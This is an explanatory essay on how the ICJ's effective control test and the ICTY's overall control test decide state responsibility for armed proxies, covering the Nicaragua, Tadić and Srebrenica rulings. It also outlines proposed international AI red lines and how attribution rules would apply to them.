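# Effective Control and Overall Control: How International Courts Split over Attribution, and What It Implies for AI Red Lines

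## Attribution, the courts involved and the meaning of an AI red line

Effective control and overall control are two legal tests for deciding when a state is legally responsible for the acts of an armed group it supports. They come from two courts in The Hague, which reached opposite conclusions about the same army. In 1999 the appeal judges of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) held that the Bosnian Serb army had fought on behalf of Yugoslavia, governed from Belgrade, and under its overall control, according to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić*. In 2007 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that the massacre of Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica, which members of that army's command had ordered, was not an act of the Belgrade government. But the ICJ did find that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide, according to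 Morgan-Foster and Savoie's (2007) *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*, which puts the dead at over 7,000.

The rulings differ partly because they concern events in different years. Duško Tadić, the defendant in the first case, committed his crimes in 1992. The Srebrenica massacre took place in July 1995, and the ICJ noted that Belgrade and the Bosnian Serb leaders had begun to differ over strategy by then. The judges also disagreed about the law. The ICJ considered the ICTY's test and rejected it for deciding when a state is responsible.

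### Why a state needs rules of attribution

A state can act only through people or groups. The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) starts from this "elementary fact". The Commission (ILC) is a UN body of legal experts that writes down and develops international law, and courts now treat its 2001 articles as the standard text on state responsibility. Under those articles, a state commits a wrong when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Attribution means treating what a person or group did as an act of the state, whether or not the act was lawful.

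The ICJ applied both conditions in 1980, in the case of the American embassy in Tehran. Militants had stormed the embassy on 4 November 1979 and taken 52 Americans hostage. The Court did not have sufficient evidence that any Iranian authority had ordered the attack, so it did not attribute the attack to Iran. Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities then approved the occupation and decided to prolong it. From that point, as the ICTY recounts in its Tadić appeal judgment, the militants were agents of the Iranian state and Iran was responsible for what they did. Iran was also responsible during the first phase because its authorities had failed in their duty to protect the embassy. This is a duty to prevent, which a state breaches by its own inaction, whether or not the attack is attributable to it.

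Most cases are easier than Tehran, because the person who did the harm either held a public post or did not. A police officer who impounds a foreign visitor's car on a false charge acts for the state, while a thief who takes the same car acts for himself, whatever his nationality. Lawyers call the officer a state organ, meaning a body or official that belongs to the state under its own law. The officer's rank makes no difference. The International Law Commission (2007) noted in the printed edition of its commentary that claims commissions after the Second World War consistently treated the acts of mayors and police officers as acts of the state. A state also can't avoid responsibility by showing that the officer broke orders. The Commission's leading example is the Caire case of 1929, in which two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, failed, took him to the local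 barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible for the murder because the officers had used their official status and the means that came with it.

In theory, the law could attribute to a state everything that its citizens and companies do. The International Law Commission explained that it does not do so, both to confine responsibility to conduct that engages the state as an organisation and to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. Jurists advising the League of Nations had already drawn a similar limit after assassins on Greek soil killed the chairman and several members of an international commission marking out the Greek-Albanian border in 1923. They answered that a state is responsible for a political crime of this kind only if it has neglected reasonable measures to prevent the crime or catch the criminal.

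A militia that takes a foreign government's money and weapons but has its own commanders falls between the officer and the thief. Under Article 8 of the ILC's text, a state is responsible for the conduct of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, but the two Hague courts disagree about how much control that takes. The ICJ asks whether the state controlled the operation in which the violation occurred. For an organised armed group, the ICTY asks whether the state helped to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military activity in general, besides paying, arming or training it. Governments can fight through proxies at little legal risk under a strict test, but a loose test makes them responsible for crimes they neither ordered nor wanted.

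Both tests belong to what lawyers call secondary rules. A primary rule tells people what they must or must not do, such as "do not park in front of the fire station". A secondary rule determines who answers for a breach and with what consequences, such as whether a delivery firm is liable when its driver parks there and what it must pay. The same rule would apply if the driver had been speeding. Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who gave the ILC's project its structure, insisted on keeping the two kinds separate, and the Commission wrote its articles to cover all of a state's obligations, from border treaties to the ban on genocide. States may write a special rule into a particular treaty, but otherwise the general rules apply, so an argument about militias in Bosnia can bear on a treaty about an unrelated subject.

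### What each court decides, and about whom

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) hears disputes between states, and only when they have consented. That consent can be limited to certain issues. The ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) explains that in the Srebrenica case, consent rested solely on a clause of the Genocide Convention, so the judges could rule on genocide but not on other breaches of the laws of war. A state that loses may have to stop what it is doing or make reparation, but the ruling is not a criminal conviction and sends nobody to prison.

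The UN Security Council created the ICTY in 1993 to try individuals for crimes in the Yugoslav wars. The tribunal sent people to prison but never tried a state, and it closed on 31 December 2017. Attribution came up because some of the counts against Tadić alleged grave breaches, which are serious violations of the 1949 Geneva Conventions that a person can commit only in an international armed conflict. To convict him on those counts, the judges had to find that the Bosnian Serb forces were fighting on behalf of another state, so they needed a test for deciding this. The finding had consequences for Tadić, and the press release for the ICTY's *Tadic Case* (1999) announced guilty verdicts on nine additional counts.

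The International Criminal Court, also in The Hague, is the permanent court for trying individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. It has operated since 2002. It also has to classify conflicts as international or internal, so it faces the same problem the ICTY did.

The defendant at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg is always a state. Individuals, and sometimes other governments, complain that a member of the Council of Europe has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The court faces questions about proxies when a state keeps troops or props up a local administration abroad.

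Parties set up an arbitral tribunal to decide a single dispute or a batch of disputes, and its authority ends once it has done so. The French-Mexican commission that decided the Caire case was one such tribunal. Another, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, heard Americans' claims arising from the 1979 revolution. In the Yeager case, it held Iran responsible for revolutionary guards who had forced an American to leave the country, although the guards had no formal place in the state at the time. Many arbitrations today are between a foreign investor and a government, and the tribunal often has to decide whether the body that harmed the investment acted for the state.

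International law has no supreme court to choose between two conflicting tests, as one eventually would in a national legal system. The ICTY's Appeals Chamber reviewed only the decisions of the ICTY's own trial judges. A party that loses at the European Court of Human Rights cannot take its case to the ICJ, and the ICJ cannot overturn a criminal conviction or an arbitral award merely because it disagrees with the legal reasoning.

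The ICJ's judgments also have a narrower reach than its standing might suggest. Under Article 60 of the Court's Statute, a judgment is final and cannot be appealed, and a party can reopen it only by requesting revision on newly discovered facts. But under Article 59, it binds only the parties, and only in that particular case. The 2007 judgment therefore bound only Bosnia and Serbia. It did not bind Georgia or Russia when Georgia sued Russia at the ICJ in August 2008 over the acts of separatist authorities in South Ossetia and Abkhazia, and it could not oblige any other tribunal to adopt its reasoning.

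In practice, judges read one another's rulings, and the ICJ seldom departs from its own. In 2007 it described the test it had used since 1986 as settled. Other courts give ICJ rulings great weight but are not bound to follow them. As a result, separate courts and specialised bodies of law develop different rules on the same point, which lawyers call fragmentation. *The Responsibility of Outside Powers for Acts of Secessionist Entities* (2009), an article on separatist regimes with foreign backers, describes the test of control as perhaps the most cited example of fragmentation.

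### The several meanings of "effective control"

The same article describes "a lot of confusion" about the tests, some of which comes from the vocabulary. In the dispute between the ICJ and the ICTY, effective control means a state's control over a particular operation, and the question is whether a violation committed during that operation is the state's own act. The phrase on its own names the ICJ's test only when used in this sense.

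The European Court of Human Rights uses nearly the same words about territory. Whether a state controls an area abroad helps to decide whether people there fall within its "jurisdiction" and can invoke the European Convention against it. In Loizidou v. Turkey (1996), brought by a woman cut off from her property in northern Cyprus, the Court pointed to the large number of Turkish troops on the island and found "effective overall control", a phrase that combines the names of both Hague tests. The Court also blurred the separate questions of jurisdiction and attribution by saying that this control made Turkey responsible for the policies and actions of the local administration. The ICTY's judges read the case as support for their own approach, but conceded that it concerned a state's control over another administration rather than over an armed force.

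Military lawyers also use the term "effective control" when they ask whether an army is occupying foreign land. An occupying power has duties towards the people who live there, including a duty to keep order, and it can breach them without having directed any militia. When criminal courts decide whether to convict a commander for crimes by subordinates whom the commander failed to stop, effective control means the material ability to prevent or punish those crimes. A general can have that ability over a battalion even if no one has shown that a foreign government controlled what the battalion did on a given day.

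### What an AI red line is

An AI red line is a prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that people judge unacceptable whatever its benefits. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public campaign for such prohibitions, opened on 22 September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign. Its signatories urge governments to reach an international political agreement on red lines, with robust means of enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed at the launch, and the list has since grown to more than 300, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award in computing.

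The organisers do not endorse a particular list of red lines and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats, but they offer examples. One would forbid states from giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Another would forbid the uncontrolled release of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) that can attack critical infrastructure through computer networks. A third would forbid the development of systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation.

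These examples do not all restrain the same people. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, separates red lines on uses, which limit the people who deploy a system, from red lines on behaviours, which its developers must rule out in advance by design. The nuclear example is a red line on use, and self-replication is one on behaviour. According to the post, some lines are also much easier to draw than others. Self-copying is identifiable, whereas a ban on "power-seeking" would need a way to tell it from an ordinary request for more computing power.

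The campaign's organisers envisage enforcement through a treaty, national regulators and a technical inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They do not say which court would decide whether a state had crossed a red line.

If a treaty forbids states to release such agents, a state breaks it only through conduct that the law treats as the state's own. When a private company or a hacking group releases the agent with government funding, the rules of attribution decide whether that government has broken the treaty, unless the treaty also obliges it to prevent releases by others.

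## Nicaragua v. United States (1986): the effective control test

The ICJ first set out the effective control test in a case about the contras, rebels who fought Nicaragua's Sandinista government in the 1980s with American money and weapons. Nicaragua brought the case in April 1984. The United States argued that the Court had no jurisdiction, lost on that point in November 1984 and then withdrew, so it was absent when the judges heard evidence in September 1985. The judges still had to satisfy themselves that Nicaragua's claims were well founded. They relied on Nicaragua's witnesses, congressional reports, official statements and, with some caution, the press.

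### What the United States did for the contras

The Sandinistas led the revolution that overthrew the dictator Anastasio Somoza in July 1979. Former members of his National Guard then began raiding Nicaragua from Honduras in small, badly armed bands. According to testimony in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the American government decided in September 1981 to plan operations against Nicaragua, which it suspected of helping guerrillas in El Salvador. Press reports put the contras at about 500 men that December and 12,000 by November 1983.

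Much of the detail came from Edgar Chamorro, a former political leader of the FDN, one of the two main contra groups. In a sworn statement, he said that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) paid the FDN's directors, supplied its equipment, including boots, rifles, mortars and radios, and passed on intelligence about Nicaraguan troop movements from satellites and intercepted calls. Argentine officers paid by the CIA first trained the force, and CIA staff gradually replaced them. Chamorro also said that the CIA chose or approved the FDN's political leaders and general staff and gave tactical directions. In 1983 it told the contras not to destroy farms and crops, and in 1984 it told them to destroy them.

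The International Court of Justice accepted much of this. It found that the United States had "largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organized" the FDN, and that American advisers had at least collaborated closely in planning a number of operations. But it was not satisfied that the United States had created the contras, since some armed opposition existed before the aid began. Nor was it satisfied that the United States had devised all their strategy and tactics. American trainers and advisers stayed outside Nicaragua, and the contras did the fighting inside the country alone, apart from some raids on ports and similar targets.

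Nicaragua accused the contras of killing prisoners and civilians, and of torture, rape and kidnapping. It described this as a deliberate tactic to spread terror, and asked the Court to hold the United States responsible for these crimes as its own acts.

### Whose acts were American acts

The Court considered each group of people involved separately. Attribution was straightforward for American military personnel, because an air force crew is a state organ and control did not have to be proved. In paragraph 91, the Court attributed to the United States both the high-altitude flights that photographed Nicaragua and the low-altitude flights that caused sonic booms over the country in November 1984.

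The CIA also employed people from unidentified Latin American countries, whom it called "Unilaterally Controlled Latino Assets", or UCLAs (paragraphs 75 to 86 of the judgment). In early 1984, after the US president had authorised the operation, people paid by the CIA laid mines in or near three Nicaraguan ports. According to Nicaragua, the mines killed two people, wounded 14 and damaged or destroyed 12 vessels. Chamorro said that a CIA official had instructed him to announce over clandestine radio that the FDN had mined the harbours, although the FDN had played no part.

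The Court attributed the mining to the United States because it found that those who laid the mines had acted on the CIA's instructions, with supervision and logistical support from American agents. It reached the same conclusion about seven attacks on ports, oil installations, patrol boats and a naval base, which UCLAs carried out and Americans helped to plan and direct. It rejected Nicaragua's claims about two other attacks for lack of evidence. One was a light aircraft's attack on Managua airport. The contra group that claimed responsibility had reportedly bought the plane from the CIA, but there was no evidence that the CIA had planned the attack.

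The contras were a harder case. Nicaragua argued that they were mercenaries with no real autonomy, which would make all their offences American acts, like those of a regular army unit. In paragraph 109 the Court considered whether there was so much "dependence on the one side and control on the other" that it should equate the contras with an organ of the US government. It found complete dependence only in the early years. The contras kept fighting after Congress stopped military aid in October 1984, so by then they could evidently survive without it.

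The rebels' dependence on the United States was not enough by itself. A government that can cut off a rebel army's supplies has the potential to control it, but the Court wanted proof that the United States had used this potential "in all fields", and found no clear evidence that it had.

Even if the contras as a whole were not an American force, the United States could still have been responsible for particular killings or kidnappings. The Court held in paragraph 115 that Nicaragua would have to prove that the United States had "effective control of the military ..." during which the violations took place. It was not enough to have general control over a highly dependent force, or to play a "preponderant or decisive" part in paying, training and supplying the contras, selecting their targets and planning their campaign, because the contras could well have committed such crimes without American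 control. The Court did not explain what a state must do, beyond choosing targets and planning, to have effective control of an operation.

In paragraph 116, the Court concluded that the contras were responsible for their own acts and the United States for its own conduct towards Nicaragua, including conduct connected with the contras' acts. The Court therefore did not decide whether the contras had committed the crimes Nicaragua alleged.

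It is debatable how much of this result came from the law and how much from gaps in the evidence. *Determining U.S. Responsibility for Contra Operations Under International Law*, an early critique, agreed with nearly all of the judgment but argued that the Court, which had cited insufficient evidence, should have held the United States fully responsible for the contras' violations of the laws of war. The American withdrawal probably widened the gaps, since CIA officers who knew what they had told contra commanders did not testify for their government. But the words "preponderant or decisive" also set a legal requirement, which more evidence of money and training would not have met unless it also tied the United States to particular operations.

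### What the United States answered for

The United States still lost most of the case. By twelve votes to three, the judges held that it had broken the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs by training, arming, equipping, financing and supplying the contras. American officials had done all of this themselves, so attribution was simple. In paragraph 241 the Court explained that a state intervenes unlawfully if, in order to coerce another state, it supports armed bands that aim to overthrow that state's government. The Court found that the contras had this aim and that the United States intended to coerce Nicaragua, so it did not need to establish that the United States also wanted an overthrow.

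The same majority found that the United States had used force unlawfully. The mining and the attacks on ports were obvious instances, but the Court also counted arming and training the contras, even though the contras fired the weapons themselves. In paragraph 228 it held that the "mere supply of funds" was intervention but not force. The Court rejected the United States' defence that it was protecting El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica from Nicaragua.

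The judges came closest to linking the United States to the contras' crimes when they considered a training manual, *Psychological Operations in Guerrilla Warfare*, which the CIA gave to the FDN in 1983. It advised "neutralizing" judges, police officers and other officials in front of an assembled local population, hiring professional criminals for selected "jobs", and provoking violence at demonstrations to create martyrs. About 2,000 copies went to FDN members, although Chamorro said he had the pages with some of the worst passages torn out and replaced. The CIA officials responsible already knew of allegations that the contras were committing atrocities, and said they had meant the manual to moderate the contras' behaviour.

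Under general principles of humanitarian law, a state must not encourage fighters to commit violations. The Court found by fourteen votes to one that the United States had broken this rule, but in the same item of the ruling it found no basis for treating any resulting crimes as American acts. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, voted for this item, though he dissented from most of the other findings against the United States.

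Roberto Ago (1986), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Ago*, doubted the finding. Ago, the architect of the ILC's project and by then a judge at the Court, thought his colleagues had given too much space to a manual that apparently few contras had received. He also had difficulty seeing how "encouragement" could make a state responsible under general international law, particularly when nobody had proved that it had any effect. Under a strict rule of attribution, more depends on other prohibitions, and judges may disagree about how far those extend.

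The Court ordered the United States to stop its unlawful conduct and make reparation. Nicaragua asked for an immediate award of at least $370.2 million. The judges declined to award a sum then, and observed that Nicaragua had based its evidence of losses on a wider American responsibility than they had found. Nicaragua would have to show what injury each unlawful American act had caused. The Court never fixed an amount, because Nicaragua dropped the case in 1991.

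### One test or two

Lawyers have since disagreed about whether paragraphs 109 and 115 state two tests or one. On the two-test reading, the law treats an unofficial group as a state organ if the group depends completely on the state and the state exercises a matching degree of control over it. The state is then responsible for everything the group does in that capacity, including crimes that nobody ordered. If the group keeps some real independence, the state is responsible only for operations that it effectively controlled. On the one-test reading, a court always needs proof that the state effectively controlled the particular operation, however dependent the group was.

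The dispute became public in the Tadić case. In 1997 the ICTY's trial judges looked for effective control when deciding whether the Bosnian Serb army was in substance a Yugoslav organ, thereby combining the two passages. Gabrielle Kirk McDonald, the presiding judge, dissented and read *Nicaragua* as containing two tests. The prosecutors argued for her reading on appeal, but the Appeals Chamber rejected it in 1999. It thought that the ICJ had distinguished state officials from private individuals and applied a single test to private individuals, which required specific instructions. In its view, the UCLAs met this test but the contras did not.

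Stefan Talmon's *The Responsibility of Outside Powers for Acts of Secessionist Entities* agrees with McDonald, and Álvarez Ortega (2015) also finds two tests in the judgment. Marko Milanović, in *State Responsibility for Acts of Non-State Actors*, calls McDonald's interpretation the correct one. He says the Appeals Chamber and Antonio Cassese, one of its judges, conflated the tests, and he puts much of the blame on the ICJ's unclear drafting.

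The wording somewhat favours the view that the Court applied two tests. After finding in paragraph 110 that it could not equate the contras with American forces, the Court added that this did not settle the whole question of responsibility, which would make little sense if the inquiry were over. Paragraph 109 also concerns the status of a whole force, while paragraph 115 concerns operations in which violations occurred. But the Court opened paragraph 115 by referring back to paragraph 110, as if continuing the same argument, and in paragraph 116 it returned to whether "any acts" of the contras were American. In 2007 the Court confirmed that it had meant two tests. Milanović treats that confirmation as authoritative, but the ICTY's judges did not have it in 1999.

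Ago's opinion does not fully match either reading. He voted with the majority and agreed that the UCLAs' conduct was attributable to the United States, but because they belonged, like the CIA's own staff, to public bodies with governmental powers. On that view, they were not private people under state control. He would attribute the contras' conduct to the United States only where American authorities had "specifically charged" some of them with a particular act or task. He did not treat complete dependence as a separate ground for attribution.

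He also disliked the word "control". He preferred the Court's statement that general control did not prove that the United States had "directed or enforced" the crimes, and he found the later references to controlling the contras less precise. They might also lead readers to confuse the case with one in which a state controls another state and is responsible for that state's wrongful acts. His own formula sounds narrower than effective control, although "a particular task" might cover a raid that the CIA had assigned.

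### The missing authority for the threshold

Whether paragraphs 109 to 116 contain one test or two, the Court cited no earlier judgment, arbitral award or instance of a state accepting or refusing responsibility for rebels it had armed in support. This is awkward because the Court was applying customary rules of attribution, and customary law develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires it.

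Ago, who voted with the majority, made a similar complaint. He saw a "paucity of legal reasoning" on the point and regretted that the Court had not mentioned its 1980 refusal to attribute the initial attack on the Tehran embassy to Iran. He thought the Court could also have relied on the ILC's draft articles, which he believed matched the result in *Nicaragua*.

That support is only partial. The Tehran judgment shows that private attackers do not become a government's agents just because it approves of their attack immediately afterwards. But the Court had no evidence that Iran had spent years training and supplying the militants, so the case gives little guidance on how much control is needed when a state has done so. The ILC's draft referred to people acting "in fact on behalf of" a state, and a judge could accept that phrase while requiring more or less control than the Court did in Nicaragua.

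Milanović argues that everybody agrees a state is responsible for a group under its complete control and for acts under its effective control, so those who want a looser rule should have to prove that states accept one. Cassese thought the ICJ should have had to disprove the looser rule, and he detected a "tinge of oracularity" in its pronouncements. Milanović concedes that the Court should have engaged more fully with the precedents the ICTY had collected.

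If attributing private conduct to a state is a "rare exception", as Ago put it, Milanović has the stronger argument about who bears the burden, because anyone who wants to widen an exception should normally have to justify it. But this makes the strict rule a default without showing that states had ever settled on effective control as the dividing line. The objection therefore weakens the Court's reasoning more than its result.

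### Why a strict rule might be right

The best argument for the rule is that a state should answer only for what it does. When American officials give rifles to rebels, the United States is acting, and the law can forbid it. If one of the rebels later shoots a prisoner without American instructions, the United States has made the crime easier but has not committed it. Attributing the shooting to the United States would treat a government that armed a brutal force the same as one that ordered a murder.

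A looser test would also misdescribe the rebels. Ago stressed that many contras came from groups that had opposed Somoza and later broke with the Sandinistas. Foreign aid was vital to them, but in his view they were still Nicaraguans fighting a civil war for their own reasons. Milanović argues more generally that loose tests rely on a fiction to treat armed groups as state agents, at a time when such groups have become more important in their own right.

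Critics answer that a strict rule encourages governments to break the law through proxies. Rowe (2025) calls the ICJ's approach overly restrictive and wants the court to adopt the overall control test in armed conflicts. Milanović replies that this presents a false choice between holding a state responsible for everything a group does and not holding it responsible at all. He gives the example of Afghanistan, which neither directed nor controlled al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001 but was still responsible for supporting the group and letting it use Afghan territory to harm other states. He adds that the overall control test would not have changed the result, because if either controlled the other, al-Qaeda controlled Afghanistan.

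The *Nicaragua* judgment partly supports Milanović's answer, since the United States was liable for intervention, force and encouragement but not for the contras' crimes. Even so, Nicaragua lost its claim for the killing, wounding and kidnapping of its citizens. His answer also requires another rule that the state could have broken and a court with jurisdiction to apply it. Nicaragua could invoke the customary rules on force and intervention, but Bosnia could not do so in its later case against Serbia because it was confined to the Genocide Convention.

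## Prosecutor v. Tadić (1999): the overall control test

Duško Tadić owned a café in Kozarac, a town in the Prijedor district of north-western Bosnia. Bosnian Serb forces attacked the town on 24 May 1992. Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, took part in the attack and in the persecution of the district's non-Serbs. He later became the first person the ICTY convicted after a contested trial.

Part of Tadić's case depended on the date of the attack. Until 19 May 1992 the Yugoslav People's Army was fighting in Bosnia under orders from Belgrade, and the tribunal's judges agreed that this made the conflict international. The army formally withdrew that day, five days before the attack. If only Bosnians were fighting one another when the attack took place, the conflict had become internal and Tadić could not be guilty of grave breaches. The prosecutors therefore had to show that the Bosnian Serb army was still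 fighting for Yugoslavia.

### The army that stayed behind

In early 1992 the Yugoslav army had about 100,000 troops and more than 700 tanks in Bosnia, according to trial findings quoted in the ICTY's 1999 appeal judgment, *Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić*. On 15 May the UN Security Council demanded that the army's units stop interfering there. Belgrade appeared to comply by sending the non-Bosnian soldiers out, but it also moved Bosnian Serb soldiers in from units elsewhere. The troops who stayed kept their equipment and became the army of Republika Srpska, the Bosnian Serbs' self-declared state.

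In the Trial Chamber's judgment of 7 May 1997, two of the three judges, Ninian Stephen and Lal Chand Vohrah, applied *Nicaragua* and asked whether Yugoslavia had effective control of the Bosnian Serb army, which they took to mean command and control. They accepted that this army depended almost completely on Yugoslav supplies for its offensives and that Yugoslavia still paid its officers, but thought this proved only a potential for control. They found no evidence that Yugoslavia had ever directed the army's operations or felt any need to, since the two shared the same war aims, and they concluded that the Yugoslav and Bosnian Serb armies were allies.

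As a result, they acquitted Tadić of every grave breach charged. They still convicted him, wholly or in part, on 11 of the 31 counts, for crimes against humanity and violations of the laws or customs of war, both of which the tribunal could punish in an internal conflict.

Gabrielle Kirk McDonald, the presiding judge, dissented only on the grave breaches. She called the creation of the Bosnian Serb army a "legal fiction". Some troops had moved, the army had a new headquarters staff and the units had new names and insignia, but the weapons, commanders, suppliers, paymasters and objectives were the same. She read *Nicaragua* as setting a test of dependence, and concluded that under this test the conflict had been international throughout.

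### From prisoners of war to state responsibility

The prosecutors appealed against the acquittals, arguing that the law of state responsibility was irrelevant to a criminal trial and that a "demonstrable link" between the Bosnian Serb army and Yugoslavia was enough. Tadić's lawyers defended the effective control test. They conceded that the facts would satisfy a demonstrable link test, but objected that it was unclear how strong the link had to be.

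The five appeal judges started with the Third Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects prisoners of war (paragraphs 92 to 95). Under Article 4, members of a militia count as lawful combatants only if the militia belongs "to a Party to the conflict" and meets other conditions, such as carrying arms openly. The judges inferred that if a militia fighting its own government belongs to a foreign state, the conflict is between two states.

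The Convention does not define "belonging", and the judges found the Red Cross commentary on it vague. They drew on a 1969 decision by an Israeli military court in Ramallah, which had refused to treat captured Palestinian fighters as belonging to any party. No government at war with Israel accepted responsibility for them, and Jordan had outlawed their organisation. The appeal judges inferred that a state may use irregular fighters only if it is prepared to accept responsibility for them, and that belonging must therefore involve control by the state and allegiance by the group.

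The judges still had to decide how much control was required. In paragraph 98 they found that humanitarian law had no criteria of its own, so they turned to the general rules on state responsibility. They rejected the prosecutors' argument that those rules were irrelevant. They reasoned that both the ICJ and the ICTY have to decide when a person without an official post acts as a *de facto* organ of a state, meaning an organ in practice though not in law. The consequences differ, because at the ICJ the state becomes responsible for the person's acts, while at the ICTY the conflict becomes international. But according to paragraph 104, the conditions for being a *de facto* organ "logically" must be the same.

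This step brought the tribunal into conflict with the ICJ, and lawyers still disagree about whether it was necessary. Antonio Cassese, one of the five judges, later defended it in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment* (2007), arguing that international courts often have to apply rules from outside their own field. The European Court of Human Rights, for instance, interprets criminal law when a complaint requires it. Milanović objects that the reasoning is circular, because rules of attribution identify who answers for a breach and so cannot also determine which obligations applied.

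Cassese shows that the judges were entitled to consult the law of state responsibility, but not that they had to take their test from it. When one body of law lacks a test, judges can borrow one from another field or develop one that suits the purpose at hand. In Tadić, that purpose was to decide which rules protected the people of Prijedor.

### Why the judges rejected *Nicaragua*

Because they had chosen this route, the judges had to justify departing from the ICJ's test. They argued that the test was inconsistent with the purpose of attribution and with the practice of courts and states.

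The Appeals Chamber said that the law attributes private conduct to states so that governments cannot use private people to do what their own officials may not do and then disown them. This purpose does not require the same degree of control in every case. If a man hired by a government blows up a foreign power station, a court needs proof that the government told him to do it or publicly approved of it afterwards, because general authority over him would not connect the government to that crime. If a government hires a private detective to guard a foreign diplomat and he mistreats the diplomat instead, the government is responsible because he was carrying out its assignment.

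In paragraph 120, the judges distinguished organised armed groups from individuals acting alone, because such groups have a chain of command, a set of rules and outward symbols of authority, and their members normally do what the leaders require. A state that has overall control of such a group is therefore responsible for the group's activities, even those the state did not order or had forbidden.

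The judges compared this with a state's responsibility for its own soldiers. In the Youmans case of 1926, Mexico had ordered soldiers to protect Americans from a mob, but the soldiers took part in killing them. Mexico argued that they had disobeyed orders. The claims commission held Mexico responsible anyway, because soldiers who loot or injure people always break some rule, and a state would otherwise never be liable for such acts.

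Youmans supports less than the judges inferred from it. Mexico was held responsible for disobedient soldiers because they were already part of its army. The disputed question is whether a militia should count as its foreign backer's own force. A rule about disobedience doesn't answer that, and neither does the militia's internal discipline, because a chain of command connects the man who fires the shot only to the militia's commander. A court still has to connect the commander to the foreign government.

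Cassese argues that if a state supports a hierarchical group broadly and systematically, and also helps coordinate its military actions, the state will normally have a say in what the group does. This is plausible when the state pays the officers of the group's army, but less convincing when the group takes part in joint planning and could still refuse the state's wishes.

The judges gave more weight to practice, which they called "determinative of the issue". In their view, courts had required specific instructions only for individuals and loose groups. They cited the Tehran embassy case, the ICJ's ruling on the CIA's UCLAs, and the claim of Alfred Short, an American whom armed revolutionaries had ordered to leave Iran. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal rejected Short's claim in 1987 because the revolutionaries were not state organs and Ayatollah Khomeini's anti-American speeches had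 not specifically called for expulsions.

For organised armed groups, the judges cited four decisions in which the court had not asked whether the state gave specific instructions. They also cited state practice to show that aid alone was not enough for attribution. Several governments had given bases, money or weapons to the African National Congress, the Palestine Liberation Organization and SWAPO, the Namibian independence movement. Other states, including the ones the movements were fighting, had not attributed the movements' acts to the governments that supported them.

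### Three ways to act for a state

The judges set out three tests (paragraphs 137 to 145). For an individual, or a group without military organisation, a court must find that the state gave specific instructions for the act or publicly approved of it afterwards.

For an organised armed group, the test is overall control. The state must support the group and have a role in organising, coordinating or planning its military actions, but it does not have to plan every operation, choose the targets or order particular attacks.

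The remaining test covers people who act as part of a state without holding a post in it. The Tadić appeal judges took it mainly from war crimes trials. In 1945 a British military court tried Polish prisoners who had been given authority over other inmates by the administrators of German concentration camps. The appeal judges in Tadić read that case as treating these prisoners like German officials. Pieter Menten, a Dutchman who did not formally belong to the German forces, wore a German uniform and took part in killing civilians in Poland, most of them Jews. In 1978 the Dutch Court of Cassation accepted that he could be regarded as a functionary of the enemy.

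The overall control test would probably have changed the outcome in *Nicaragua*, since the ICJ had found that the United States supported the contras extensively and collaborated closely with them in planning some of their operations. Cassese wrote in 2007 that the United States should have been held responsible for the contras' killings, rapes and torture, although it was very unlikely to have ordered them.

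In paragraph 138, the appeal judges required "more extensive and compelling evidence" of control when the fighting takes place outside the controlling state's territory, as it did in *Nicaragua*. In paragraph 140, they added that the threshold may be easier to reach when the controlling state is a neighbour that wants to enlarge its territory, which closely described Yugoslavia's position in Bosnia. They cited no precedent for either adjustment.

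### What Belgrade did in 1992

The judges found that Yugoslavia had exercised overall control of the Bosnian Serb army. After May 1992, non-Bosnian officers still served in that army, in posts equivalent to their old ones, and Yugoslavia paid both them and the Bosnian officers. The Yugoslav and Bosnian Serb armies had the same structure and ranks, and their headquarters had a communications link for everyday use. Yugoslav units also kept fighting in Bosnia alongside the Bosnian Serbs.

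The trial judges had looked for orders from Belgrade that overrode the local corps commander. The appeal judges thought such orders would rarely have been necessary, because the two armies "were of the same mind". They also thought the trial judges had too readily accepted appearances that Belgrade had deliberately created. Accepting such appearances would show governments that they could escape responsibility by reorganising an army and declaring it independent.

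Some of the evidence came from the Dayton peace talks in November 1995. Yugoslavia and Republika Srpska sent a joint delegation, with three people from each side, and Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, had the casting vote. Yugoslavia's foreign minister signed one of the undertakings on behalf of Republika Srpska. The judges conceded that this was only indirect evidence about 1992.

The appeal judges also relied on a dispute between Yugoslavia and Republika Srpska. In August 1994 Yugoslavia broke off relations and closed the border to everything except food, clothing and medicine. The Bosnian Serb leaders later accepted Belgrade's authority, and the judges saw this as a sign of how much control Belgrade had. But if Yugoslavia had to blockade Republika Srpska to get its way, it was not obviously in control beforehand. The episode is better evidence that Republika Srpska depended on Yugoslavia,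 which the trial judges had already accepted.

The appeals judges did not fully preserve the trial findings, although they said they were changing only the legal test. They described it as uncontested that Yugoslavia had "directed and supervised" the Bosnian Serb army's operations, yet they quoted a passage in which the trial judges found no evidence that Yugoslavia had ever directed those operations. The trial judges had accepted only that the two headquarters coordinated their activities as allies.

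Coordination is part of the definition of overall control, but the appeal judges insisted that cooperation between allies was not enough. A court therefore has to distinguish a state that coordinates a group's actions from one that coordinates its own actions with the group's. In Tadić, the shared officers, pay and command structure made it reasonable to see one army instead of two. These facts were strong enough that they might also have met McDonald's stricter test, so they show little about where overall control begins.

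### From the army to Tadić's victims

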